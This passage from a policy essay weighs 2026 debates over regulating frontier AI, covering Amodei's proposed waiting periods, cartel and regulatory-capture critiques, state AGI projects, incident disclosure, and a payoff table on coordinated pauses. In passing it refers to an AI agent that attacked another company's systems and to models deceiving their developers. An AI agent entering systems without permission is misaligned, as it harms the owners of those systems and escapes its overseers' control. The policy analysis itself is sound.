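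Anthropic partly took up *Reason*'s suggestion when it delayed its next model. But on the same day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked Congress for much stronger rules. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their release and their internal use. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

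Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) replied the same afternoon that Amodei had "a short memory." The administration had already blocked Anthropic's models in June, and now he was offering officials a permanent power to do the same. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't define the "unacceptable risk" that would justify blocking a model. That leaves officials with the kind of discretion Hayek warned against.

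In October, Lincicome (2026) of the Cato Institute was still concerned with government shareholdings. In *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?*, he warned that they had already begun to politicize business decisions and encourage coercion and corruption. That is a good argument against public ownership, but it leaves open how private laboratories should contain their agents.

David Sacks had already objected in August that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected long waits for approval and feared that China would not accept such limits. Many libertarians share his argument, but he had helped run AI policy for an administration that bought shares in private companies.

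### Is a slowdown a cartel?

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, accuses the leading AI companies of wanting to form a cartel. The magazine is not libertarian, but the argument draws directly on the economics of regulatory capture. According to the article, the laboratories lose money because each has to keep paying for larger models. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind.

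The article compares Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver with the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries write their own codes of competition in 1933. It also cites railroads that lobbied for laws requiring published rates, which prevented members of a rail cartel from secretly undercutting each other. Embedded evaluators would similarly make it hard for a laboratory to speed up in secret.

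That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what the agreement is for, because any agreement needs a way to catch members who cheat, whether they want to keep prices high or prevent accidents.

*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), published in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, argues from a market-liberal position that Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "Bootleggers and Baptists," in which preachers wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons and smugglers wanted the same for profit. The article casts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in both roles. It also rejects public control, arguing that states have been the most destructive users of dangerous technology.

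Amodei's choice of evaluators adds to the suspicion. METR has received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Such a large contract gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

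However, several facts don't fit the cartel theory well. Anthropic delayed its own training before its rivals had agreed to do the same, which a company interested only in profit would usually avoid. In the midterms, Anthropic gave about $40 million to groups linked to the pro-regulation side, while OpenAI had helped found the main group on the other side. Amodei's rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they might help smaller developers catch up. A startup would face the full burden only as it approached the leaders, though that is also when it would start to threaten them.

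Anthropic has said that it expects to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do so too. Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case for antitrust law. Congress could allow companies to agree on waiting periods and security standards but not on prices, customers or release dates, and it could make the permission expire. A waiting period required by law would make a private agreement unnecessary, but officials would have to enforce it. Critics who reject both would have to rely on each company's willingness to wait.

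### Would a state project have contained the agents?

A government AGI project could stop every test at once without any competitor gaining from the delay, and it could spend more on isolated computers than a company that has to earn the money back. But it would have a strong reason to test how well its agents could attack other computers, since that is one of their military uses, and its managers might feel the same pressure from China that OpenAI felt from Anthropic.

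There is also little reason to expect a government project to admit its mistakes sooner. The Atomic Energy Commission told people living near its test site that they were safe. In July the public learned of the attack because the victim was an independent company that chose to announce it. Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told the company to preserve its documents. A secret federal project could classify the same evidence, and a state prosecutor would have much more trouble getting it.

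The recovery also gives some support to the case for having many developers. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack because Claude's safeguards against hacking got in the way. If one state laboratory had controlled all capable models, a victim of that laboratory might have had to ask it for help. Open models also help attackers, who can likewise use them without permission.

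Private disclosure was still inadequate. OpenAI chose which week the outsiders could examine, and the Australian government waited months. Existing state laws would not necessarily have helped, since California's law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might apply, but that is open to dispute. Requiring companies to notify the owner of any system their agent enters without permission would be a very light rule. It resembles existing laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data, and it wouldn't require a license or a regulator with power over research.

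### When one company keeps going

A duty to report accidents doesn't make anyone slow down. An example with invented numbers shows when voluntary restraint can last. Two laboratories each decide whether to wait for a safety check. If only one waits, the other gains $30 billion of business, and the one that waits loses $50 billion because some of its staff and investors leave as well. Each laboratory that doesn't wait also adds a 4 percent chance of an accident that would hurt both.

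The table gives the expected result in billions of dollars, depending on how much an accident would cost each laboratory.

| What they do | An accident costs each $500 billion | An accident costs each $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 each | 0 each |
| One carries on, the other waits | +10 for the first, −70 for the second | −10 for the first, −90 for the second |
| Both carry on | −40 each | −80 each |

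At $500 billion, each laboratory does better by carrying on, regardless of what the other does, so both carry on and each loses $40 billion. Promises to wait don't help, because each laboratory would gain by breaking its promise. A law that made both wait would leave both better off.

At $1 trillion, a laboratory that trusts the other to wait will wait too, because carrying on alone would cost it $10 billion. If it expects the other to carry on, it will also carry on. At that figure, evaluators who can confirm that both are waiting might be enough, and Anthropic's conditional offer to pause makes sense. Liability could help move companies from the first case to the second, but only up to the amount their owners can pay.

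The real race has more than two companies. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's first essay, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to commentary carried by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases show that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind, though they aren't evidence that Google was careless, and no public agreement required it to wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

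Libertarians could probably accept a fixed waiting period more easily than any other rule. Companies would know it in advance, it would apply to all the leading developers, and no official would choose among research projects. Amodei's version would appeal to them less because an agency could extend the wait and block models outright. Even under a fixed rule, someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, and a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

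Competition with China limits how long the wait can be. Amodei estimates that the American lead is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Two waits of 60 to 90 days in one year would add up to four to six months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the newest model, but a country with a six-month lead couldn't ignore it.

An agreement with China would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that the nuclear powers banned atmospheric tests in 1963 but not underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. A government AGI project wouldn't solve this problem, because owning every American laboratory wouldn't help the US government see inside Chinese ones.
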